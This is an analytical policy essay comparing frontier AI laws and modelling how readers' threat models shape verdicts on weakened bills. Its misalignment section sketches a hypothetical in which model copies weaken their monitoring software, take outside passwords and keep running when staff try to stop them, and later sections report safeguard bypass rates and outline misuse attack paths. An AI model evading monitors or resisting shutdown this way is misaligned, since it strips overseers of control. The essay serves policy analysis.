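# How the Assumed Threat Model Changes the Value of Provisions in an AI Law

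## Provisions, weakened bills and three threat models

Lawmakers in several American states, in Congress and in the European Union have written rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Drafters tend to drop some duties and soften others before these bills become law. Well-informed observers then read the same final text and disagree about whether most of the bill survived or legislators gutted it.

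New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, shows how two readers can both understand a law's text correctly and still disagree about how much it was weakened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, because the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act followed in March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the act's core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists provisions from earlier drafts that the final act lacks, including third-party audits and whistleblower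 protections. The repealed wording, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, also prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the replacement has no such ban. The changes therefore removed little of value to a reader who mainly wanted disclosure, but they removed the most important clause for a reader who wanted the law to stop a dangerous release.

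A provision is a single duty, power or protection in a law, such as a duty to report accidents. Dilution is the removal or softening of provisions between an earlier and a later version of a bill. The retention share is the risk reduction an evaluator expects from the later version, divided by the risk reduction the same evaluator expects from the earlier one. An evaluator who says "most of it survives" might mean a retention share of 0.8, and one who says the bill was "gutted" might mean 0.1.

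Two people with identical beliefs about AI can report different retention shares for the same bill if they compare it with different earlier drafts. California's frontier law, SB 53, began without a duty to hire outside evaluators, gained one in July 2025 and lost it again before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The duty counts as lost if the final text is compared with the July draft, but not if it is compared with the first.

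A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and where someone could stop it. A timeline is an evaluator's probability distribution over when AI becomes capable of that harm. Timelines matter because provisions have start dates. A California State Assembly committee analysis explains that the audits in one draft of SB 53 would have begun only in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. Someone who expects the danger in 2028 would have seen little value in the audit clause even before legislators cut it.

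### Three accounts of the harm

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause large harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose someone with two years of laboratory training wants to start an epidemic. They open an account with an AI service, disguise their questions as vaccine research, and get the model to work out why their cultures keep failing. They grow enough of the pathogen and release it in an airport. A law could stop this plan early by making the developer find out before release whether the model gives such help, or by making it harder for strangers to access the model or steal its weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). A report of an earlier, failed attempt could also lead other companies to block the same disguise.

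In 2026, the cyber version of this worry led the White House to consider government review of AI models before release. CSIS notes that the administration was responding to reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. However, the executive order issued that June made the review voluntary.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and in the extreme case humans lose control of it. In one hypothetical case, a company trains a model by rewarding it for finishing long engineering tasks. The model develops a tendency to get around whatever blocks a task, including the software that monitors it. Months before any public release, the company sets thousands of copies to work on the company's own code, including the monitoring software. The copies weaken the monitoring, obtain passwords for outside servers,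 and keep running there when staff try to stop them.

In this scenario no customer ever uses the model, so a test that the law requires only before public release comes too late. The chances to intervene are inside the company. The law could require managers to assess the risks of internal use, or to report a model that deceives its monitors. A worried engineer could warn the authorities. Staff could shut the copies down while they still run on the company's own machines. Parts of this scenario have happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists, among documented events, models exploiting previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to external databases. The last step, a system that nobody can stop, remains conjecture.

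Power concentration means a small group, in a company or a government, using AI to gain or keep power without checks. A leader who wants to ignore an election result normally needs thousands of officials, soldiers and analysts to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of their work, allies at a frontier developer could supply the leader with a model that the public has never seen and that obeys a handful of people. The group could use it to watch opponents, read their messages and run agencies whose staff have resigned. A law could make this harder by requiring the developer to disclose what its unreleased models can do, giving outside auditors access, or protecting an engineer who discovers the model's secret instructions. A law that lets the government halt models could also make things worse, because the government could use that power against a rival's models.

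Existing American laws fit these accounts unevenly. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database, bases most of its duties on a definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Weapons help is misuse and evading control is misalignment, while an unsupervised cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person started it. The definition does not describe a seizure of power, and it expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal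 government. New York and Illinois use the same definition with the same exclusion.

### Six provisions and the laws that contain them

As of December 2026, three states have enacted frontier AI laws, but only California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already applies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its safety framework and audit duties don't apply until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU AI Act of 2024 gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties (model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity), and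 a voluntary Code of Practice explains them in more detail.

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Six provisions come up again and again in these debates.

Pre-release testing provisions require a developer to run experiments on a model before customers get it, for instance to learn whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. They differ in who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and publish a summary of the results by the day of release, but the law sets no pass mark. Under the SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals,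 government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. In the annual audit in Illinois, by contrast, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, which need not involve testing any model.

A shutdown provision requires a developer to keep the technical means to halt a model and the copies the developer controls. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained one. By mid-2026, CSIS judged that the idea had lost support, since none of the newer state bills it examined included it. That judgment may already be out of date, because in September *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new attempt in the US Senate. A shutdown mechanism has no effect until someone uses it, so its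 value depends on who may order a shutdown and how quickly they would notice a reason to.

Compute reporting rules require developers or data center operators to tell an authority about training runs that use very large amounts of computing power. They can also require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers. The three state laws use compute only to set their scope, covering developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

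Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the government when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three cut the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York keep these reports out of public records, so other companies learn from them only if the state shares the lessons.

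Whistleblower protections bar companies from punishing or silencing employees who report dangers or violations. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

A published safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure its model weights and respond to incidents. The developer chooses most of the content, but once it has published the framework, the state can fine it for breaking its own rules, by up to $1 million per violation in California.

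| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer's own method; summary published | Same as California | Same as California, plus compliance audit | Model evaluation, internal or external |
| Shutdown capability | No | No | No | No |
| Compute reporting by cloud providers | No | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity, under the Code |
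| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes | Through a separate EU directive |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Through the Code |

### Why a count of clauses misleads

Counting the provisions left in a weakened bill can miss important differences between laws. In the table, California has some form of four provisions and New York has three, so New York's law looks weaker by that count. But New York gives developers a fifth of the time that California does to report an incident, fines repeat offenders up to $3 million compared with California's $1 million, and gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. Whether these differences outweigh the missing whistleblower clause is an open question.

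Much of the weakening that a count of provisions misses comes from definitions. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as only an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognizing that AI employees need a secure way to report concerns, but faults the resulting protections.

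The reporting duty has a similar gap. Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a developer could lose its best model to a criminal group and owe the state no incident report until somebody got hurt. It would also owe no report if its model broke into another company's database, so long as nobody was injured, the damage stayed below the catastrophic threshold and the model did not deceive its own developer in the process. For someone worried about misuse, a report would help most at the time of the theft. Yet a count of provisions would list incident reporting as present whether or not the duty covered such a theft.

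Provisions also depend on one another. A safety framework is worth more if an auditor checks whether the company follows it, and a test result is worth more if someone can block the release. Removing one clause can therefore lower the value of several that remain, but it can also have little effect if another clause does the same job.

Finally, a count gives every clause equal weight, although informed readers consider some more important than others. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders that a federal law must at minimum include binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserve attention. CSIS, by contrast, described whistleblower protections as highly effective for their cost and regretted their removal from the RAISE Act. *Regulating the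 Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, called mandated transparency the right starting point.

The reasons given for these rankings only partly reflect different fears. The coalition letter dwells on models that escaped human oversight, which suggests a concern with misalignment. But its main argument for binding standards is that companies have broken the public's trust and cannot set their own rules. Someone who worries only about bioterrorism could fully agree with that argument. Bailey's reason is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, which is a view about regulation rather than about a particular threat.

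The value a reader assigns to a provision also depends on what they expect companies to do without it. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A reader who expects competition to make them backslide will see much more value in the legal duty than one who expects them to continue.

The evidence has to show how much of the disagreement over weakened bills comes from threat models and timelines, and how much comes from other things, such as trust in companies, confidence in regulators, or the draft each reader started from. If threat models explain most of the disagreement, readers who fear different harms should value the same clauses differently even when they agree about companies and regulators. If threat models explain little of it, people who share a fear should disagree about a weakened bill nearly as often as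 people who do not.

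## The arithmetic from beliefs to verdicts

Two sets of numbers connect a reader's beliefs about AI to a verdict on a weakened bill, even if the reader never writes them down. The threat share, q(t), is the fraction of all expected AI harm that the reader assigns to threat t, where expected harm is probability times severity. Someone who expects 60% of the harm to come from misuse, 30% from misalignment and 10% from power concentration has threat shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score, r(i,t), is the percentage of threat t's expected harm that provision i would remove. A testing duty that scores 9 against misuse would remove 9% of the expected harm from misuse.

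A provision's worth is its score against each threat, multiplied by that threat's share and added up:

worth of provision i = Σ<sub>t</sub> q(t) × r(i,t)

Suppose testing scores 9 against misuse, 3 against misalignment and 1 against power concentration. For the person above, it is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so it would remove 6.4% of all the AI harm they expect. A bill is worth the sum of its provisions. A softened provision keeps part of its score, and a deleted one keeps nothing. The retention share is the later text's worth divided by the earlier text's worth.

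### An invented bill with six provisions

The example bill below contains the six provisions that recur in debates over frontier AI laws. Its scores are invented to show the method and are not estimates of any real law's effect.

| Provision | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 9 | 3 | 1 | Cut |
| Shutdown capability | 1 | 6 | 0 | Cut |
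| Compute reporting | 4 | 2 | 3 | Cut |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 4 | 1 | Kept |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 | 4 | 6 | Kept |
| Published safety framework | 2 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| **Original bill** | **20** | **20** | **12** | |
| **Final law** | **6** | **9** | **8** | |

Legislators cut three of the six provisions, so retention is 50% by a count of provisions. For an evaluator who fears only misuse, the bill's effect falls from 20 to 6, a retention share of 30%. The share is 45% (9 out of 20) for one who fears only misalignment and 67% (8 out of 12) for one who fears only power concentration. These three evaluators agree on every score in the table, but they could describe the same amended bill as "gutted", "about half left" and "mostly intact".

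Hardly anyone fears a single threat to the exclusion of the others, however. The next table adds three evaluators with mixed fears.

| Threat shares: misuse / misalignment / power concentration | Original bill | Final law | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 37% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 45% |
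| 10 / 30 / 60 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 53% |

The gap between the highest and lowest verdict shrinks from 37 percentage points among the single-minded evaluators to 16 among the mixed ones. The mixed evaluators nearly agree about the law that passed, which removes between 7.1% and 8.2% of the harm each of them expects. They disagree mainly about the bill that did not pass. The evaluator most worried about misuse thinks the cuts lost 12.1 percentage points of risk reduction, while the one most worried about power concentration puts the loss at 7.1.

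That difference comes from the provision weights, which are each provision's share of the original bill's value. Testing accounts for 33% of the bill's value for the evaluator with threat shares of 60/30/10 and 16% for the evaluator with 10/30/60. Whistleblower protections account for 13% and 32%, respectively. Legislators deleted one evaluator's most valued clause but kept the other's.

Adding up scores this way assumes that each provision works independently, so it gives the wrong value for provisions that work only together. It also counts some harm twice, because it can credit two provisions with preventing the same attack. This double counting is small when the scores are small, but with scores of 50 or 60 it would make the sum useless. If each provision removed its percentage of whatever harm the others had left, the original bill would remove 18.6% of misuse harm instead of 20%, and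 retention for someone who fears only misuse would be 32% instead of 30%.

### Why mixed fears bring verdicts together

The narrowing follows from the definition of the retention share. Let T(t) be the original bill's total score against threat t, and K(t) the total score of the provisions that legislators kept. The retention share for someone who fears only threat t is ρ(t) = K(t) / T(t). For an evaluator with mixed fears,

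retention = Σ<sub>t</sub> q(t) K(t) / Σ<sub>t</sub> q(t) T(t)

Since K(t) equals ρ(t) × T(t), the same quantity can take another form:

retention = Σ<sub>t</sub> w(t) ρ(t), where w(t) = q(t) T(t) / Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) T(s)

The weights w(t) are never negative and add up to 1, so a mixed evaluator's verdict is a weighted average of the single-threat verdicts and must fall within their range. For the illustrative bill, everyone who accepts the scores must report a figure from 30% to 67%. Only someone who attributes all of the expected harm to misuse can report 30%.

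Each threat's weight in the average depends on both its share of expected harm and how much the original bill would have done about it. The evaluator with shares of 10/30/60 has products q(t) × T(t) of 2, 6 and 7.2, which add up to 15.2. Power concentration makes up 60% of this evaluator's expected harm but gets only 47% of the weight (7.2 / 15.2), because the original bill would have done comparatively little about it. The evaluator's verdict is 0.13 × 30% + 0.39 × 45% + 0.47 × 67%, or about 53%.

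This result lets us check whether threat models can explain a particular dispute. Suppose one person says that a tenth of the illustrative bill survived and another says four-fifths did. No choice of threat shares yields either figure from the scores in the table, so they must also disagree about something else, such as how well a provision works or which draft counts as the original.

The spread of verdicts depends on which provisions legislators cut. If they had instead softened all six provisions so that each lost half its effect, every evaluator would report 50%. If they had again cut three of the six, but deleted compute reporting, incident reporting and the published framework while keeping testing, shutdown and whistleblower protections, the single-threat verdicts would be 55%, 65% and 58%, and the three mixed evaluators would report 58%, 62% and 61%. Threat models produce different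 verdicts only when the cuts fall unevenly across threats, so two people with different fears may agree about one weakened bill and disagree about the next without either changing their mind about AI.

### A large share of a small amount

A law can have a high retention share and still remove little of the harm someone fears. A person who fears only power concentration says that 67% of the illustrative bill survived, but the original removed only 12% of the harm they fear, so the final law removes 8%. A person who fears only misalignment says that just 45% survived, but the final law removes 9% of the harm they fear, slightly more than for the first person.

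Retention also measures the final law against an earlier draft, while a legislator casting the last vote has to compare it with no law at all. Someone who fears only misuse can complain that 70% of the bill's value is gone and still want the remainder to pass, because removing 6% of the harm is better than removing none. Conversely, someone who thinks most of a bill survived may never have wanted it much. A public statement that a bill "was gutted" is therefore weak evidence of whether the speaker supports it.

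The overall level of worry doesn't affect the retention share either. If one evaluator expects a hundred times as much AI harm as another but divides it among the threats in the same proportions, both arrive at the same share, so an observer would be wrong to take "most of it survives" as a sign of complacency about AI. The two evaluators would probably still disagree about how much cost or delay the lost provisions justified.

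### Separating what a provision does from what matters

An argument about a bill usually mixes claims about how its provisions would work with claims about which dangers matter most. The model separates the two, which is an old idea in the study of policy disputes. The idea's best-known application concerned police ammunition.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, arguing that the old bullets too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that the new ones were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and both argued for or against each bullet as a whole. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published the case in 1976, split the question in two. They asked the policymakers what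 a bullet ought to achieve and got three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate each available bullet on those dimensions, without asking which bullet the city should buy.

The policymakers could not agree on how much each dimension should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and combined the weights with the experts' ratings. This identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was also less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that Adelman later drew from the case a distinction between three kinds of judgement. Value judgements concern what ought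 to be, factual judgements concern what is or will be, and evaluative judgements combine the two into a decision. Adelman thought policymakers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts.

Denver succeeded partly because the chosen bullet beat the standard one on all three dimensions, so people with very different priorities could prefer it. Similarly, if no provision in a bill does harm, the earlier text is at least as good as the weakened text against every threat. No set of threat shares can then put the weakened text ahead, so evaluators can differ only about how much was lost. The assumption that no provision does harm fails for some provisions when the threat is power concentration.

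In the model, the scores r(i,t) are factual judgements in Adelman's sense. An expert on laboratory biology or corporate whistleblowing could estimate them without ranking the threats. The threat shares q(t) combine factual and value judgements. The probability that someone uses AI to start an epidemic is a matter of fact, however uncertain, but how bad an epidemic is compared with the permanent loss of free elections is a matter of value. Two people could agree on every probability and still hold different threat shares, because one counts only deaths and the other also counts lost liberty.

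Critics of such schemes object that facts and values never separate cleanly. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, answer that it is enough to keep openly evaluative statements apart from factual ones, since values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in with the facts. That reply works well for misuse, where everybody counts mass deaths as harm, but less well for power concentration. An evaluator who scores a provision against that threat must first decide which uses of power, including legal ones, count as harm, and the parties to a dispute over an AI law may disagree about this.

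### The same verdict from different beliefs

Readers cannot infer an evaluator's beliefs from a retention share alone. Suppose Ana and Ben both evaluate the illustrative bill. Ana has threat shares of 60/30/10 but expects developers to run most of the misuse tests without a legal duty, so she scores the testing provision 3 against misuse instead of 9. For her, the original bill is worth 15.6 and the final law 7.1, so retention is 46%. Ben accepts all the scores in the table but has threat shares of 20/60/20, and his retention share is 45%. Their verdicts are almost the same, although Ana fears misuse most and Ben fears misalignment most. Ana's retention share is also nine points above the 37% reported by an evaluator who has the same threat shares but accepts the table's scores.

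Ana gives testing 18% of the original bill's worth and Ben gives it 21%, so asking how much testing matters would barely help to tell them apart. Asking about compute reporting would help more, since she gives it 21% and he gives it 14%. The surest method is to ask each of them directly what they fear and what they expect every provision to do. The questions must also cover their timelines, since a provision can start too late to help.

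*The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) combined two surveys on American gun policy that put questions of this kind to 173 researchers, advocates' nominees, policy commentators and congressional staff. The respondents rated 19 policies and estimated each one's effect on ten outcomes, including firearm homicides, suicides, privacy and the right to bear arms. Their ratings split them into a camp of 147 who favored restrictive policies and a camp of 26 who favored permissive ones. Smart, Morral and Schell then modelled each expert's rating of a policy from that expert's own estimates of its effects. If the camps had cared about different outcomes, the model's weights for those outcomes would have differed between the camps.

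It found almost no such difference. Both camps gave the highest priority to reducing firearm suicides and homicides, and their ratings conflicted almost entirely because they disagreed about what the policies would do. The median permissive expert thought that acquiring a gun lowers the owner's risk of dying by homicide by 25%, while the median restrictive expert thought it raises that risk by 10%. In the terms used here, the camps had similar q and different r.

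Evaluators of AI laws may be divided in the same way, in which case threat models would explain less of their disagreement than the illustrative bill suggests. But governments count gun deaths every year, whereas nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes from which to estimate threat shares, so evaluators of AI laws have more room to differ over q. It is also uncertain whether estimates shape policy preferences or the reverse. Smart and colleagues warn that experts may have bent their estimates to fit the policies they already preferred. An evaluator of an AI bill could likewise decide that the bill is good and then find that its remaining provisions work well.

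### When weights hardly matter

Research on prediction seems to cast doubt on the idea that threat shares drive verdicts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases where an outcome is predicted from a weighted sum of measurements, and found that the choice of weights often makes little difference. In one case, psychology students at the University of Oregon were scored on their test results, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges. When these measurements were put on a common scale and weighted equally, the total correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. With weights fitted statistically to past students, the correlation for new students was 0.38. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, in a smaller group of the students. Dawes and a colleague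 also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each measurement counted for or against a student, and found that on average they predicted about as well as the fitted weights.

If weights matter so little, evaluators with different threat shares ought to reach much the same verdicts. That result holds only if no weight changes sign and the measurements are not negatively correlated with one another. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a short proof of why correlation matters. It uses a table of the correlations between the measurements, put on a common scale, including each measurement's correlation of 1 with itself. Any weighted sum without negative weights has a correlation with the equally weighted sum of at least the lowest row average in that table. If scores against the three threats all correlated at 0.9 across provisions, the minimum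 would be 0.93. A provision that was good against misuse would nearly always be good against the other threats, and which threat a reader feared would hardly affect which provisions they valued.

The illustrative bill does not meet that condition. Across its six provisions, the correlations between the three columns of scores are about −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and Hand's minimum falls to 0.16. The valuations of the evaluators with shares of 60/30/10 and 10/30/60 correlate at only 0.05. The retention shares they would report across the 20 possible ways of cutting three of the six provisions also correlate at 0.05, so one evaluator's objections to particular cuts would barely help predict the other's.

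Even where the correlations are high, the choice of weights can still matter when a cut is concentrated on a few provisions. Dawes's students had some amount of everything, so moving weight from grades to test scores changed most totals only a little, whereas a deleted provision goes from its full value to zero. The retention share is the combined weight of the provisions that remain, so if testing carries 33% of the bill for one reader and 16% for another, deleting it lowers the first reader's share by 17 points more. Other cuts offset that difference only if they lower the second reader's share more, as cuts to the shutdown clause or whistleblower protections might. Such differences could average out over many bills, but that wouldn't reduce the disagreement over the one bill a legislature is weakening.

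Dawes also measured success by correlation, which reflects how well a method ranks the candidates. He defended this by arguing that most social choices mean picking the best of several options. A verdict on dilution, however, depends on how much of a bill's value remains. Two evaluators could rank ten weakened bills in the same order even if one always reported a retention share 30 points lower. Their estimates would correlate perfectly, but they could still disagree about whether each bill had been gutted.

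Dawes's evidence suggests that readers may also disagree because they combine their beliefs badly, which neither threat shares nor scores capture. He concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measurements. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades on average, but a formula that imitated how each judge weighted the measurements reached 0.50. A reader who sums up a long bill in one sentence faces a similar task with less feedback, so the sentence may not follow from their own beliefs about the threats and provisions.

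## Misuse: the case for testing and control of access

In the illustrative bill, testing before release scores highest against misuse and compute reporting comes second. People who mainly fear misuse have reason to rank real provisions in roughly the same order, because the attacker they have in mind is an outsider who can't use a model until its developer releases it or somebody steals its weights.

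### From capability to harm

A cyberattack can follow much the same path as the earlier example, in which someone planned an epidemic by asking a model disguised questions. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a hospital. The group uses a model to study a newly published security fix for a web browser, work out which flaw it repairs, and write a web page that attacks computers still missing the fix. A hospital employee visits the page, and the group gets a password. The model then moves through the hospital's network until it can lock the patient records.

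| Step | Epidemic | Attack on a hospital | Provisions that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a capable model | It can explain failed cultures | It can turn flaws into break-ins | Testing; whistleblower protections |
| The attacker gets access | Account or stolen weights | Account or stolen weights | Customer checks (part of compute reporting); published framework |
| The model does its part | Guides the laboratory work | Writes the page, crosses the network | Shutdown |
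| The harm occurs | Release in an airport | Locked patient records | None |
| Others copy the method | Same disguise at another company | Same page, another hospital | Incident reporting |

Whistleblower protections help if managers bury a bad test result and an employee knows about it. A published framework can commit the developer to guarding its model's weights so that an attacker can't steal them. A shutdown duty could interrupt the hospital attack while the model is still carrying it out, but it does little about an epidemic once the attacker has the instructions. An incident report warns other companies about a method of misuse only after someone has tried it.

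Release matters so much on this view because it is the last point at which one decision stops every outside attacker at once. Afterwards the developer has to pick attackers out from among its customers. It can still do that with a closed model, which people reach only through the developer's own service. The developer can monitor use, ban accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, developers lose those options permanently, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.)

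### What a test can show

AISI's cyber tests grade a model by how much skill a person would need to do the same tasks. Of 70 short tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 require more than ten years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task. A model that solves only the easier tasks saves a professional some time, while one that solves the hardest could give a novice abilities that few people have.

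A longer AISI test resembles the second half of the hospital attack. The model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Nobody defends the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so a good score doesn't prove that the model could get through a well-protected hospital's network. A poor score may understate the model's abilities, since testers who try harder may draw out more of them.

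These tests measure what a model does alone, but in the biological case it matters more what a person can do with the model's help. Testers can measure this directly by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing how many succeed. They can't have the novices produce a dangerous pathogen, so they have to use harmless organisms and guess how far the results apply to dangerous ones.

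Two equally capable models can also differ greatly in how easily they give help with misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but an outside group, the nonprofit SaferAI, reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

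### What makes the duty bind

A bad test result protects people only if it changes what the developer does. New York's repealed ban on dangerous releases would have forced that change. California's SB 53 only requires the developer to publish the result, which it can do as late as the day of release, when attackers can also start using the model.

Publication can still work indirectly, because a company that reports an alarming result and releases the model anyway risks lawsuits and bad press. But the company decides how much to reveal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in general terms. Bullock sees a related weakness in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from mid-2026. The regulator could penalize a developer for not hiring an auditor, but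 the developer might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

Suppose legislators changed the illustrative bill's testing clause from a bar on release to a duty to publish, and left the other five provisions unchanged. Suppose this cut the clause's effect against every threat by two-thirds. Someone counting provisions would still find all six intact. The retention share would be 70% for an evaluator who fears only misuse, 90% for one who fears only misalignment, and 94% for one who fears only power concentration.

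### Checking the customer

A developer can also limit who gets access to a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, but it planned to hold back the weights for only two weeks.

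In cybersecurity, a developer often needs to know who is making a request because it can't tell from the request alone whether the purpose is harmful. A hospital's security team might ask a model the same questions as criminals would. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser. The researchers called the work a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and no company hosting the model refused. A filter that reads only the requests would have to block both the security team and the criminals, or neither, but a developer could use a register of known organizations to tell them apart. Biology is probably easier, since few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. A developer could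 refuse everyone except laboratories it knows.

Registration fails if the attacker works for an approved organization or steals a login from someone who does. It also lets companies and governments decide who gets the strongest tools, which is a problem for anyone worried about power concentration.

Cloud providers can also check who rents their chips. But a rule that applies only to very large training runs would miss the hospital attack, because using a finished model is cheap. Once Epoch AI's researchers had built their test setup, breaking each Firefox version cost them about $1,000 in computing. A rule covering every company that hosts a capable model would catch more attacks, although an attacker could still run downloaded weights on private machines.

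### The open-weight objection

How much testing and customer checks help depends on what other models an attacker can get. Someone who fails a check at Anthropic can download an open-weight model instead, if a capable enough one exists. A release duty on a few developers therefore keeps a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too.

That may not take long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open models with the closed models that had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison includes only publicly available closed models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached those scores earlier in private.

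The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and early benchmark results suggested that Kimi might be better than GLM-5.3 at cybersecurity tasks. AISI's measurements suggest that the gap is narrowing. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025.

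Extending the duty to American open-weight models would not solve the problem, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's became available, and Ergo scored lower on the general index. Judging by that score, a ban on Ergo would have denied attackers few capabilities that they couldn't already get by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro.

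Shortly before Uren (2026) wrote *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. He took their reasoning to be that governments can no longer keep these abilities in friendly hands, and he agreed.

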